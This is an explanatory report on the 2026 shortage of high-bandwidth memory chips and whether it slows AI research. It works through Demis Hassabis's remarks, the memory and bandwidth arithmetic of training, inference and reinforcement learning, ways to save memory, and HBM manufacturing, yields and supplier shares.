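# Memory chip supply and the pace of frontier AI research

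## The claim that scarce memory chips slow AI research

Modern AI systems run on specialised processors, each of which needs fast memory beside it. Three companies (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) make that memory, and in 2026 they could not meet demand. In interviews in January and February 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds Google's Gemini models, said that shortages in the chip supply chain were holding the industry back. The problem he described was mostly commercial, in that more people wanted to use Gemini than Google could serve. He also made a smaller claim about research, that a laboratory short of chips can try fewer ideas because researchers have to test each new idea on a large number of chips before they can tell whether it works.

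The shortage had not eased by November 2026, when *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively, 2026) reported soaring prices for graphics processors and a gloomy outlook. If Hassabis is right about research, the output of a few memory factories affects how quickly AI improves as well as what it costs. His claim depends on a series of causal steps, several of which may not hold.

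### The basic terms

An AI chip, such as one of Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), is a processor for AI work that comes with memory in the same package. The standard working memory of computers is dynamic random-access memory (DRAM). High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM dies (small slices of silicon that hold the circuits) right beside the processor. Data moves between the processor and this stack much faster than between a processor and an ordinary memory module.

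Compute is the amount of calculation that a company has available or uses. Engineers measure it in chip-hours or in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition. A big experiment needs many chips because one chip would take too long to run it. For example, an experiment that keeps 1,000 chips busy for 30 days uses 720,000 chip-hours, which would take one chip about 82 years.

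Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, often many billions of them, until the model does its task well. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, as when Gemini answers a question, and companies call it serving when the output goes to users. A final training run produces the model that a company releases. Hassabis's claim about research concerns experiments, which are runs of any size that researchers make to learn whether an idea works. An experiment may involve inference as well as training, because researchers have to run a model to find out how good it is.

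### What Hassabis said

In January 2026 the news site Semafor published *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026), an interview in which Hassabis discussed the growing number of firms competing for scarce components and electricity. "Right now, it's memory chips, but it'll probably be something else tomorrow," he said. In economists' terms, he was calling memory the binding constraint, the input that limits total output, so that more of any other input would add nothing. He also expected the constraint to move, so a sudden glut of memory might help only until something else ran short.

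In the same interview, he said that AI companies had entered an era of full commercialisation and now had to "balance serving with training". He also said the slower pace "may be a good thing", because people had much to think through, from commercial questions to philosophical ones, before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived. He defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind.

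The interview's line that HBM shortages have constrained AI's ability to scale quickly is Albergotti's summary, not a quotation. In the same sentence, Albergotti also blames a pullback in open research, and on that point Hassabis is on record as saying that commercial pressure kept laboratories from sharing some of their work as openly as before. So memory was not the only constraint even in the interview where Hassabis named it outright.

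In February he told CNBC that limits on supply were constraining deployment "for sure", because Google saw far more demand than it could serve, according to Financial Express' *Supply chain issues 'a choke point' for AI development*. He was milder about research, saying, "It does constrain a little bit the research." He explained that researchers need many chips to try out an idea on a scale large enough to show whether it will work. Google's own TPUs did not free it from the problem, since their production still depended on "a few suppliers of a few of the key components".

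The remarks by Hassabis that Financial Express quotes directly do not include the word "memory". He talks about chips, components and a strained supply chain, and he uses "choke point" for any place where capacity is tight. CNBC may well have asked him about memory, and given the January interview, he almost certainly had it in mind. Still, what he says about research is more direct evidence that chips were short than that memory was the reason.

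He was also complaining about chips before he complained about memory. In January 2025, a year before the Davos interview, Semafor's *Google DeepMind CEO on the AI tricks up the company's sleeve* reported him saying that when a model is popular, "you only have a set amount of chips", and more of them have to go to serving it. Google apparently normally has more ideas than chips, so the memory shortage can at most have made an existing problem worse.

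Hassabis explained the mechanism more fully in a podcast with the investor Harry Stebbings, which Readit's *Demis Hassabis on Google DeepMind's Return to Startup Roots* dates to 2026. According to the transcript on the website Versolexis, he named compute as the biggest bottleneck in AI, partly because bigger models perform better and partly because researchers need it for experiments. "The cloud is our workbench," he said. Researchers have to test a new algorithm at "a reasonable scale", or it may not hold up in the main system. The need for compute therefore grows with the number of researchers and ideas.

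Hassabis had inside knowledge of how Google divided its chips, but as head of a laboratory under commercial pressure, he also had a reason to blame suppliers. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Google's models were about six months behind the best on coding. (Hassabis stepped down as chief executive that month and became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*, Engadget, 2026.) Still, someone looking for an excuse would probably have claimed more than "a little bit", which makes the modest version of the claim easier to believe.

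The stronger version of the claim spread more widely than the modest one. *DeepMind CEO Identifies Critical Hardware Bottleneck Threatening AI Scaling* (2026) says Hassabis called the memory shortage the "single most critical" choke point for the advance of AI. The Vietnamese headline of Báo Hà Tĩnh's *CEO Google DeepMind* calls scarce HBM the bottleneck holding back AI worldwide. In Bulgaria, Money.bg's *Само три фабрики в света държат изцяло бъдещето на AI* reported that the shortage was "suffocating" the industry. The headline refers to three factories that hold AI's whole future, but the article refers to three companies. Borecraft's *The Coming Memory Famine* warned of a "hardware wall" above body text that consists of a chatbot's apology for being unable to open the link.

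These versions exaggerate the size of the effect and tend to omit the difference between deployment and research. The difference matters because a company that cannot serve all its customers this quarter can recover much of the lost revenue when the chips arrive, while being unable to test its ideas may leave it with a worse model next year.

### Five links from memory to progress

For scarce memory to slow AI progress in the way Hassabis described, five things have to hold:

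1. A shortage of memory reduces the number of AI chips that manufacturers can finish.
2. Fewer AI chips leave a company with less compute than it would otherwise have had.
3. Less compute means fewer or smaller experiments.
4. With fewer large experiments, researchers prove fewer new ideas.
5. With fewer proven ideas, AI improves more slowly.

Each link can hold fully, partly or not at all. One way to keep track is to give each link a pass-through: the percentage by which the result falls for every one per cent fall in the cause. For small shortages the effects roughly multiply:

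fall in progress ≈ shortfall in memory × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If each of the five links had a pass-through of 0.8, a 10 per cent shortfall in memory would slow progress by about 3.3 per cent. If any link had a pass-through of zero, even a severe shortfall would not slow progress by this route. A pass-through can also exceed one, in which case the link amplifies the shortage. Nobody has measured all five numbers, and the 0.8 is only an illustration, but the formula shows why strong evidence for one link reveals little about the chain as a whole.

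**From memory to chips.** A finished AI chip needs a processor, stacks of HBM and a packaging plant to join them into one unit. The number of finished chips is the smallest number that processor supply, memory supply or packaging capacity allows. Suppose there is enough memory for 120 chips and enough processors for 130, but the plants can package only 100. Losing a tenth of the memory then changes nothing, because the rest is still enough for 108 chips. Hassabis's own forecast of "something else tomorrow" implies that this first pass-through, from memory supply to chip output, will drop towards zero at some point.

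A company calculates with all the chips it owns, including those it bought in earlier years, so a shortage slows the growth of its compute without shrinking what it has. For example, a hypothetical company with a million chips might order 500,000 more and receive 400,000. Its deliveries would be 20 per cent short, but its total would be 1.4 million chips instead of the planned 1.5 million, a shortfall of under 7 per cent. The pass-through, meaning the ratio of the second shortfall to the first, is about a third. The shortfall in computing power would be somewhat larger than the shortfall in chips, because new chips are usually faster than old ones.

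A worldwide shortage can also affect buyers unevenly, because a rich buyer can outbid the others and get everything it ordered. But there is decent evidence that this shortage reached even the buyers best placed to avoid it. Google looks like one of them, and Financial Express credits it with some protection from its own chip designs and its long relationships with suppliers. Google's parent, Alphabet, planned to spend between 175 and 185 billion dollars on infrastructure and AI chips in 2026, Báo Hà Tĩnh reported, yet its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, conceded that supply was still tight, according to Money.bg.

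**From compute to experiments.** A compute shortage can cut research by a larger percentage than it cuts total compute. Suppose the invented company needs 900,000 chips to serve its users and will not make any of them wait. It had planned to keep 600,000 for experiments and final training runs, and now it has 500,000. Its total compute is under 7 per cent below plan, but the compute left for building better models is about 17 per cent below. If the company lets users wait instead, its researchers may lose nothing. Hassabis's two answers to CNBC, "for sure" for deployment and "a little bit" for research, suggest that in early 2026 Google was closer to the second policy, with users bearing most of the shortage. Other companies could choose differently, and Google could change its policy in another year.

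**From experiments to proven ideas.** Hassabis's argument depends on there being ideas that do well in a small test and fail in a large one, or the reverse. Where small tests predict large results well, a laboratory can do most of its sorting on a few chips and save the large runs for the most promising ideas. A second reason to expect a pass-through below one is that researchers who have to cancel a sixth of their experiments will cancel those they think least promising, and so should lose less than a sixth of their discoveries. How much less depends on how good their hunches are, since they run experiments partly because they cannot tell in advance which ideas are good.

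Laboratories can improve models by finding new ideas or by doing more of what already works. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs* (Kantrowitz, 2026), an interview published on 29 January, quotes Hassabis as saying that known techniques still had "plenty of headroom". He leaned towards the view that these would not be enough to reach AGI, because one or two big innovations were probably still missing in areas such as continual learning, the ability to go on learning after training has finished. If he is right, a laboratory that tests too few ideas might see little harm for a year or two and a good deal more later. In the Versolexis transcript, he similarly told Stebbings that the last set of ideas was running out of potential and that laboratories that could invent new ones would pull ahead.

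However, improving a model with known techniques also takes chips. If scarce memory leaves a laboratory short of compute, the laboratory may have to make its final training run smaller, and the released model will then be weaker even if every experiment went ahead as planned. This makes Hassabis's claim hard to check from outside, because a disappointing model looks much the same whether the company tested too few ideas or trained the model on too few chips.

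## What memory does in an AI experiment, and how to use less of it

An AI experiment needs enough memory capacity to hold all the data the chips are working on at once, and enough bandwidth to deliver that data fast enough to keep the processors busy. A run that exceeds the capacity crashes, while one that lacks bandwidth still finishes but takes longer and leaves much of the processor idle. How much a memory shortage slows research therefore depends on the kind of experiment and on how far software can reduce the memory it needs.

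### How much has to fit

A model consists of parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 1.5 billion parameters, which take up 3 GB at the usual 16 bits (2 bytes) each. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) explains why training the same model takes at least 24 GB.

For every parameter, the training program calculates a gradient, a number that gives the direction and strength of the change needed to reduce the model's errors. Adam, the most common rule for turning gradients into changes, keeps two running averages per parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square, so that one odd batch of text doesn't change the model too much. Most training does its heavy arithmetic in 16 bits because that is faster, but keeps a master copy of each parameter in 32 bits because rounding to 16 bits would erase many of the small changes.

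| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight (16-bit) | 2 |
| Gradient (16-bit) | 2 |
| Master copy of the weight (32-bit) | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient (32-bit) | 4 |
| Running average of its square (32-bit) | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

Engineers still use the 16-byte convention, as *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) does. Some optimisers keep coarser averages and so need less memory, though Rajbhandari and colleagues warn that this may affect how reliably training converges.

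A trillion parameters at 16 bytes each need 16 TB of memory. NVIDIA puts 288 GB on its Blackwell Ultra chip and 141 GB on the older H200, so the model needs at least 56 of the newer chips or 114 of the older ones. The true number is higher because training also has to store activations, the intermediate results of each layer, until it has calculated the gradients. For GPT-2, with a batch of 32 passages of about a thousand tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), the activations took up about 60 GB. Some memory is also wasted in gaps too small to use. In extreme cases, Rajbhandari and colleagues saw programs run out of memory with over 30 per cent of it still free.

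Even so, 56 chips is very few for a company that trains trillion-parameter models, and time is a much tighter limit than memory. MatX, a start-up that designs AI chips, cites the standard estimate by Kaplan and colleagues (2020) that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If every parameter is used for every token, training a trillion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. A Blackwell Ultra does at most 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, so 56 of them would need almost seven years. A laboratory that wanted the model in three months would need about 1,500 chips running at full speed, and more in practice. In 2019, Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that a trillion-parameter model would fit on 1,024 GPUs of the day but could take over a year to train.

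Smaller experiments fit easily on one chip. A model with ten billion parameters needs 160 GB, which leaves 128 GB of a single Blackwell Ultra free for activations. Training it on 200 billion tokens would take that chip at least 28 days, and researchers would much rather use 28 chips for a day. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (Iso, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA experiment on a model with eight billion parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model needed 128 GB, and the experiment used 32 chips with 186 GB each.

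A memory shortage leaves a laboratory with fewer chips, so experiments take longer or wait in a queue, but small ones remain possible. Limited memory capacity can prevent a university group with a handful of chips from running an experiment at all, but it is unlikely to prevent a company like Google from doing so.

### How fast the data has to arrive

Engineers estimate the effect of bandwidth with a formula known as the roofline:

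attainable speed = the lesser of (peak speed) and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

"Operations per byte" means how much arithmetic a program does with each byte it fetches from memory. A program has to do a lot with each byte to run at the processor's peak speed, because otherwise it is limited by how fast the bytes arrive.

NVIDIA lists 3.35 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 1,979 TFLOP/s (trillion operations a second) of 16-bit arithmetic for its H100 chip. The chip reaches the second figure only when the data contains a particular pattern of zeros, so *All About Rooflines*, a chapter in Google DeepMind's 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, halves it to about 989. Dividing 989 by 3.35 gives about 295, the number of operations a program has to do per byte to keep an H100 fully busy.

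Pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict existing text, easily meets this threshold. All the text is available from the start, so the chip can fetch a weight once and use it on thousands of tokens. In the textbook's example, each chip handles about 16,000 tokens at a time.

Generating text requires much more memory traffic per operation. A model generates one token at a time and has to read all its weights from memory again for each one. Each 2-byte weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, or one operation per byte. By the roofline formula, the H100 can then reach at most 3.35 TFLOP/s, about a third of one per cent of its peak.

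A model with 30 billion parameters fills 60 GB of an H100's 80 GB of memory. The processor reads all the parameters for each token, which takes about 18 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most 56 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token takes 0.06 milliseconds, and the processor is idle the rest of the time.

The remedy is batching, or working on many requests at once. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to every request, so with a batch of 100 it does about 100 operations per byte and produces almost 100 times as many tokens in the same time. At about 295 requests, the processor becomes the limit.

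But each request needs memory of its own. To choose the next token, the model refers back to everything earlier in the text, and to avoid recalculating it all at each step, the chip stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. The size of this key-value cache for one request is:

cache in bytes = 2 × layers × heads × head size × bytes per value × tokens

The 2 stands for keys and values. Heads are the parallel units in each layer that look back at earlier tokens, and only heads with their own keys and values count here. *Transformer Inference*, a set of notes on the DeepMind textbook, works through a model with 18.4 billion parameters, 64 layers, 8 heads and a head size of 256. At one byte per value, each token's keys and values take 262 kB, so a request with 128,000 tokens of context takes 33.5 GB, compared with 18.4 GB for the weights, also at one byte each.

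An H100 has room for those weights and only one such request, so it cannot run a batch of 295. With 4,000 tokens of context, each cache is about 1 GB and the chip can hold 58 requests, still far too few to keep the processor busy. Limited memory capacity therefore reduces speed by keeping batches small.

Batching also doesn't save any time reading the caches, since each request has its own and the chip has to read all of them at every step. In large batches, according to How To Scale Your Model, reading the caches takes longer than reading the weights. MatX estimates that, for this reason, models with about 70 per cent efficiency in training have fallen to about 10 per cent in inference. MatX sells chips meant to do better, so its 10 per cent figure may be too low, but the roofline model also predicts lower efficiency in inference.

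### Why reinforcement learning and agents need more bandwidth

Bandwidth matters little in pre-training, but it matters more in reinforcement learning, which many experiments now use. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores these attempts, called rollouts, and training makes the successful kind more likely. Each update changes the model slightly, and the changed model has to produce new rollouts, so a large part of the "training" is inference.

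*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) compiles measurements of the share of each training step spent on rollouts. Earlier studies had found roughly 70 per cent, 85 per cent and, with very long answers, over 90 per cent. The paper's own tests gave 49 per cent with ordinary answers and 58 per cent with longer chains of reasoning. The share varies a good deal with the task and rises as answers get longer.

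Generation can be slow for reasons other than memory. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, come close to testing directly whether memory is the cause. At the Chinese company Tencent, they raised the number of answers per update from 256 to 1,024 without adding any chips. Four times as many answers took only 1.74 times as long (68 seconds instead of 39), so the chips must have had a lot of idle capacity. In another experiment, doubling the batch roughly doubled the time for the training part of each step, from 101 to 209 seconds. Both results match what the roofline predicts if reading weights limits generation and arithmetic limits training.

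A second test uses speculative decoding. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass, which takes hardly more reading from memory than generating a single token. If the processor was idle anyway, the extra arithmetic should add little time. Iso and colleagues tried three guesses at a time on two tasks, and generation became 1.5 times as fast on one and 1.8 times as fast on the other. Accuracy followed the same course as before. With five or seven guesses, however, generation on one of the tasks was slower than with none, because the extra drafting and checking took more time than it saved.

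Larger batches also stop helping beyond a certain size. When Li and colleagues raised the batch size too far, the model needed 60 per cent more answers to reach the same score, and the run took 14.7 hours, against 8.4 hours for the best batch size they found. Even a laboratory with plenty of memory therefore cannot make full use of its processors just by generating more answers at once.

Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, need more memory because their context grows with every action, and the cache grows with it. Gholipour and colleagues add that agents must also reread the growing context and wait for the tools to respond. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies HBM bandwidth as the main limit on rollouts and predicts that agents will increase the share of training time spent on generation.

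Reinforcement learning also needs enough memory for training and generation together. *NgramRL* (2026) points out that the weights, gradients, running averages and key-value cache all compete for the same memory. One way to avoid this is to run training and generation on separate chips. In one experiment, Iso and colleagues used 4 of their 16 machines for training and the other 12 for generation, so three quarters of the hardware was running inference.

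Faster memory would not remove every delay. *EfficientRollout* (2026) describes how a few very long answers often hold up a step after all the others have finished, while most of the processor sits idle. Spreading one answer over more chips speeds it up, but the chips then spend more of their time waiting for messages from one another. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* estimates that the speed at which a model can generate text rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the bandwidth would make it about 26 per cent faster. More bandwidth increases the number of answers a laboratory can generate at once much more than it shortens the wait for the longest one.

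Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, also estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined memory bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, as much as about 21 million H100s. The total has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. Epoch AI treats it as a rough proxy for the world's capacity to serve AI models, and it should be about as good a proxy for the capacity to generate rollouts. The 90 per cent interval is fairly narrow, at 68 to 75 million TB/s. But the estimate covers only the five largest chip designers, and it counts chips when they ship, which may be well before anyone switches them on.

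Computing capacity has grown more slowly than memory bandwidth, at about 3.3 times a year according to Epoch AI. If both estimates hold, bandwidth per unit of compute has been rising by roughly a quarter a year, so chipmakers have not been skimping on memory. There can still be a shortage, because even a supply that quadruples every year is too small if demand grows fivefold.

### Six ways to use less memory

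The most obvious way to save memory is to store numbers in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the memory needed for the weights and the time needed to read them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says this doubles generation speed for a model with 140 GB of weights. NVIDIA's 4-bit format takes about 3.5 times less memory than 16-bit numbers. NVIDIA says the loss of accuracy is often under one per cent, though a buyer would want independent confirmation.

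The same step saves far less memory in training. If the weights and gradients shrink to one byte each and the other 12 bytes stay the same, the total falls from 16 bytes per parameter to 14. Lower precision is also riskier in reinforcement learning than in serving users. If a laboratory generates rollouts in 8 bits and trains in 16, the two versions of the model assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. Gholipour and colleagues warn that such mismatches can silently distort what the model learns.

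Sharding means splitting the stored numbers among the chips. In the simplest form of parallel training, every chip stores all 16 bytes per parameter and works on its own share of the text. For a model with 7.5 billion parameters, that is 120 GB on each chip. Rajbhandari and colleagues showed that 64 chips can each hold one sixty-fourth of this, or under 2 GB, though this requires 50 per cent more communication between chips. Splitting everything except the 16-bit weights cuts memory by up to a factor of eight without adding communication.

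In measurements from 2019, the freed memory made room for larger batches on each GPU, so doubling the number of GPUs more than doubled the speed in the range from 64 to 400. But sharding removes only duplicates, so the GPUs together still have to hold 16 bytes per parameter.

A laboratory can also discard most of the activations and recalculate them when it needs them. In the GPT-2 example, this reduces the 60 GB to about 8 GB but takes about a third more computation, because the model has to run forwards a second time. The forward run takes two operations per parameter and token, and calculating the gradients takes four, so repeating the forward run raises the total from six to eight. This makes sense when a model would not otherwise fit in memory, but it is a poor choice when chip time is scarce, as it is in a shortage.

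Offloading moves data that the AI chip seldom needs into the computer's ordinary DRAM. *Systems for Parallel and Distributed Large-Model Deep Learning Training* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which the 16-bit weights stay on the AI chip while the master copy and the running averages are in DRAM. The computer's ordinary processor updates them there. The gradients go to DRAM too. The AI chip then holds only 2 of the 16 bytes per parameter, so a trillion-parameter model fits on seven Blackwell Ultras instead of 56, not counting activations and working space.

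Moving data back and forth slows training, and in an early system that Rajbhandari and colleagues cite, it took up to half the training time. Connections have improved since, and NVIDIA's link between a Blackwell Ultra and its companion processor carries 900 GB/s, counting both directions. For a ten-billion-parameter model, each training step sends 20 GB of gradients out and 20 GB of new weights back, which takes about a tenth of a second. If the step covers a million tokens, the arithmetic takes at least 12 seconds on one chip, so the transfer adds little time, though the companion processor also needs time for its updates.

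Offloading weights would slow generation, because the chip needs every weight for every token. Fetching 20 GB over the link would take 44 milliseconds per token, compared with 2.5 milliseconds from HBM. Offloading also replaces HBM with ordinary DRAM, so it helps only as long as ordinary DRAM is easier to get. Peddie (2026) reports in *Memory efficiency becomes AI's constraint* that the AI build-out is taking up ordinary memory as well as HBM.

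Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic but often need more memory. They divide most of their parameters into groups called experts and send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for any one token. The chips still have to hold all 671 billion, because the next token may need different experts.

These models also need much larger batches. With a batch of 295 requests, DeepSeek-V3 would do only about 16 operations per byte, because each request uses about an eighteenth of the weights that the chips have to read. Keeping the processors busy would take more than 5,000 requests. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a page of technical notes, puts the economical batch for one rack of chips at around 2,000 requests and the rack's output at about a thousandth of Gemini's worldwide traffic. Google has enough users to fill such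 a batch, but an experiment might not have enough requests. Tencent's test used a mixture-of-experts model and generated 256 answers at a time, far too few to keep the processors busy.

Of the savings on this list, compressed caches probably help experiments with long answers the most. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the keys and values of all its heads into one smaller set of numbers. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports a cache of 70 kB per token, against 327 kB for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 kB for Meta's LLaMA-3.1 405B. At 128,000 tokens, the cache takes up 9 GB instead of 42 or 66, so a chip can hold several times as many requests. But the model has to learn the compression during training, so a laboratory cannot simply switch it on in a model it already has.

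Allocating cache memory more efficiently needs no such preparation. Older inference software reserved one large block of memory for each cache and left much of it empty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that this wasted 60 to 80 per cent of the cache memory, and that allocating it in small pages instead allows batches three to four times as large. Paging is now common practice, so a laboratory in 2026 could not expect to save much more memory this way.

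### Whether the savings free any chips

A laboratory that reduces the memory an experiment needs can run the same experiment on fewer chips or a bigger one on the same chips. Over the longer run, developers have mostly chosen to run bigger experiments. *FengHuang* (2025) compares OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's use of 8-bit numbers halves the memory per parameter, but the model has 3.8 times as many parameters, so it needs almost twice as much memory. The same happened with caches. DeepSeek's compression shrinks them by up to ten times, but maximum contexts grew from 8,000 tokens in Grok-1, an early model from Elon Musk's xAI, to 128,000 or 160,000 in newer models.

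These comparisons are between different companies' models, and larger models would probably have come anyway, but they suggest that saved memory rarely stays unused. How much the savings help research depends on the experiment. A test on a ten-billion-parameter model stays the same size, so any saving leaves more chips for other experiments. A near-frontier experiment, which uses almost as much compute as the largest training runs, has to grow whenever the largest models grow, and the extra size uses up the saving. The savings probably help least with the tests Hassabis was talking about, which are big enough to show whether an idea will work in the main system.

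For experiments of a fixed size, the gains can be large compared with the shortage. In tests by Iso and colleagues, speculative decoding made the whole training step 1.35 to 1.41 times as fast, which is like having at least a third more chips for that experiment. The invented company in the previous section lost about 17 per cent of its research compute. With a speed-up of 1.35, it would still run 12 per cent more experiments of this kind than it had planned.

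The shortage still reduced how much work the company could do. It would have wanted the faster software anyway, and with all its chips it would have got through 35 per cent more. Savings offset a shortage only if the shortage leads someone to make them, or to make them sooner.

There are signs that this happens. Peddie reports that Rani Borkar, who runs hardware for Microsoft's cloud business, told a conference in Taiwan that memory was "a system problem", not just a supply problem, and argued for getting more work out of existing machines. But Microsoft was clearly not counting on software to replace new chips, since Peddie also reports that it expected to spend about 190 billion dollars on capital investment in 2026, over 60 per cent more than the year before.

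## How high-bandwidth memory is made, and why three firms cannot quickly make more

Software can help a laboratory do more with the memory it has, but new AI chips need new HBM, and almost all of it comes from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. An HBM stack takes several months to make in an existing factory. Building and equipping a new factory takes two to three years. Until it opens, a company can make more HBM only by wasting less or by making less of something else.

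### From wafer to stack

HBM starts out much like ordinary DRAM. A factory builds the circuits on wafers, silicon discs 30 centimetres across. It deposits thin layers of material, prints patterns on them with light and etches away whatever the patterns do not protect, repeating these steps until each wafer holds hundreds of dies.

For HBM, the maker also etches thousands of tiny holes into each die and fills them with metal. When the dies are stacked, these through-silicon vias carry data vertically between them. *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (Burch, 2026), a study from the research arm of an investment firm, attributes HBM's speed to the short distance to the processor and the large number of parallel connections. HBM4, the generation that went into volume production in 2026, has 2,048 data connections per stack, compared with 64 for an ordinary memory module.

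The holes go only part of the way through the wafer, so the maker grinds down the back until the metal in them shows. This leaves the wafer thinner than a human hair, so it bends and cracks easily. The grinding also makes room for more layers. An HBM4 stack can be only about three quarters of a millimetre high, however many dies it contains, so the dies in a stack of 16 have to be thinner than those in a stack of 12.

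A machine then bonds 8, 12 or 16 memory dies on top of a base die, which passes data between the stack and the processor. The maker tests the dies before stacking them, to avoid including a faulty one, and tests the whole stack afterwards, because grinding, heat and pressure can damage working dies.

Finally, the stack has to pass tests by the company that designs the AI chip, such as Nvidia. This step, called qualification, can delay production even when the factory is otherwise ready. In June 2026 the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce said that SK Hynix had trouble aligning HBM4's data signals, which delayed a customer's approval and pushed volume production into the third quarter (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). SK Hynix temporarily moved some of the capacity to ordinary DRAM. The delay may have affected Nvidia less than it seems, since Nvidia was also changing the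 production schedule of Rubin, the AI chip that uses HBM4.

### How losses multiply

One bad layer usually ruins the whole stack. If every layer has the same chance of success, and failures are independent, then:

share of good stacks = (success rate per layer)^(number of layers)

| Layers | Good stacks at 99% per layer | Good stacks at 98% per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 85% |
| 12 | 89% | 78% |
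| 16 | 85% | 72% |

When a stack fails, the good dies in it are lost too. If 99 per cent of dies are free of faults once stacked, about 12 of the 1,200 dies in 100 twelve-die stacks will be faulty. Those 12 spoil about 11 stacks, so the maker loses over 130 dies.

The 99 per cent figure is only an illustration, because the makers keep their real yields secret. SK Hynix told analysts in October 2026 that its HBM4 yields were above plan and that it had raised its target, but it gave no number (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). Raising yields is the quickest way to get more HBM, since it needs no new building, but a maker that already gets 89 good stacks out of 100 can increase its output by at most about 12 per cent this way.

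Buyers can get more stacks by accepting shorter ones, since 24 dies make two stacks of 12 or three stacks of 8. SK Hynix said some customers were considering moving from 12-layer HBM4 to 8-layer HBM4E, the next generation, to build more AI chips from a limited supply. 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, mentions rumours that Nvidia is one of these customers. HBM4E dies hold more data, which makes up for much of the capacity lost by using fewer layers. If each die goes from 3 GB to 4 GB, for example, the stack's capacity falls only from 36 GB to 32 GB. A 10 per cent shortfall in memory therefore need not mean 10 per cent fewer AI chips, although each chip may have less memory than its designer wanted.

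### The trade with ordinary memory

Micron told investors in March 2024 that HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, took about three times as many wafers as standard DDR5 memory to produce the same number of bits. It expected a higher ratio for HBM4 but didn't say how much higher. HBM dies are larger than ordinary ones because the vias and the extra circuits around them take up space, and the maker loses more dies during production.

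Suppose a company uses all of its 100,000 wafers a month for ordinary DRAM, then moves 30,000 to HBM. Its output of ordinary DRAM falls by 30 per cent. If HBM needs three wafers to produce as many bits as ordinary DRAM does from one, it replaces only a third of the lost bits, so total output falls by 20 per cent. At a ratio of four to one, total output falls by 22.5 per cent. Demand for AI chips can therefore raise the price of laptops by reducing the supply of ordinary DRAM.

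The total number of DRAM bits shipped in the third quarter of 2026 was only 4 per cent higher than a year earlier, while revenue was almost five times as high, according to Counterpoint Research figures in TecnoAndroid's *CXMT scende al 9% nelle DRAM, Samsung accelera sulla produzione*. The average price per bit must therefore have more than quadrupled. The move to HBM is probably one reason shipments grew so little, along with the lack of new factory space.

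If HBM takes three times as many wafers per bit as ordinary DRAM, it has to sell for three times as much per bit to bring in the same revenue per wafer, and for more than that to cover the cost of stacking. Makers agree HBM prices with customers well in advance, so these prices did not keep up when ordinary DRAM became so expensive. By May 2026, Samsung was earning better margins on ordinary DRAM than on HBM, though it expected the gap to narrow in 2027 (S&P Global, 2026). SK Hynix also expects HBM prices to catch up somewhat next year (Korea JoongAng Daily, *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029 as profit soars to $62B*). An AI company that wants makers to switch more wafers to HBM therefore has to outbid everyone who buys ordinary memory, including AI companies themselves, whose servers use a lot of both.

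HBM made up only 12 to 14 per cent of Samsung's and SK Hynix's DRAM revenue in the third quarter, if two sets of estimates are about right. The investment bank Bernstein estimated HBM revenue at 8.7 billion dollars for Samsung and 7.6 billion for SK Hynix. TrendForce put their total DRAM revenue at 72.8 billion and 55.3 billion dollars, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. Most of the boom in revenue came from ordinary DRAM, which cloud companies wanted more of for their servers. Their demand did the most to push up contract prices.

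### Three suppliers

The table combines TrendForce's figures for DRAM with Counterpoint's for HBM. Micron's HBM shares are what remains after subtracting those of the other two firms, so they are upper limits.

| Company | DRAM revenue, Q3 2026 | HBM revenue, Q1 2026 | HBM revenue, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 37.8% | 21% | 33% |
| SK Hynix | 28.7% | 58% | 50% |
| Micron | 20.6% | up to 21% | up to 17% |

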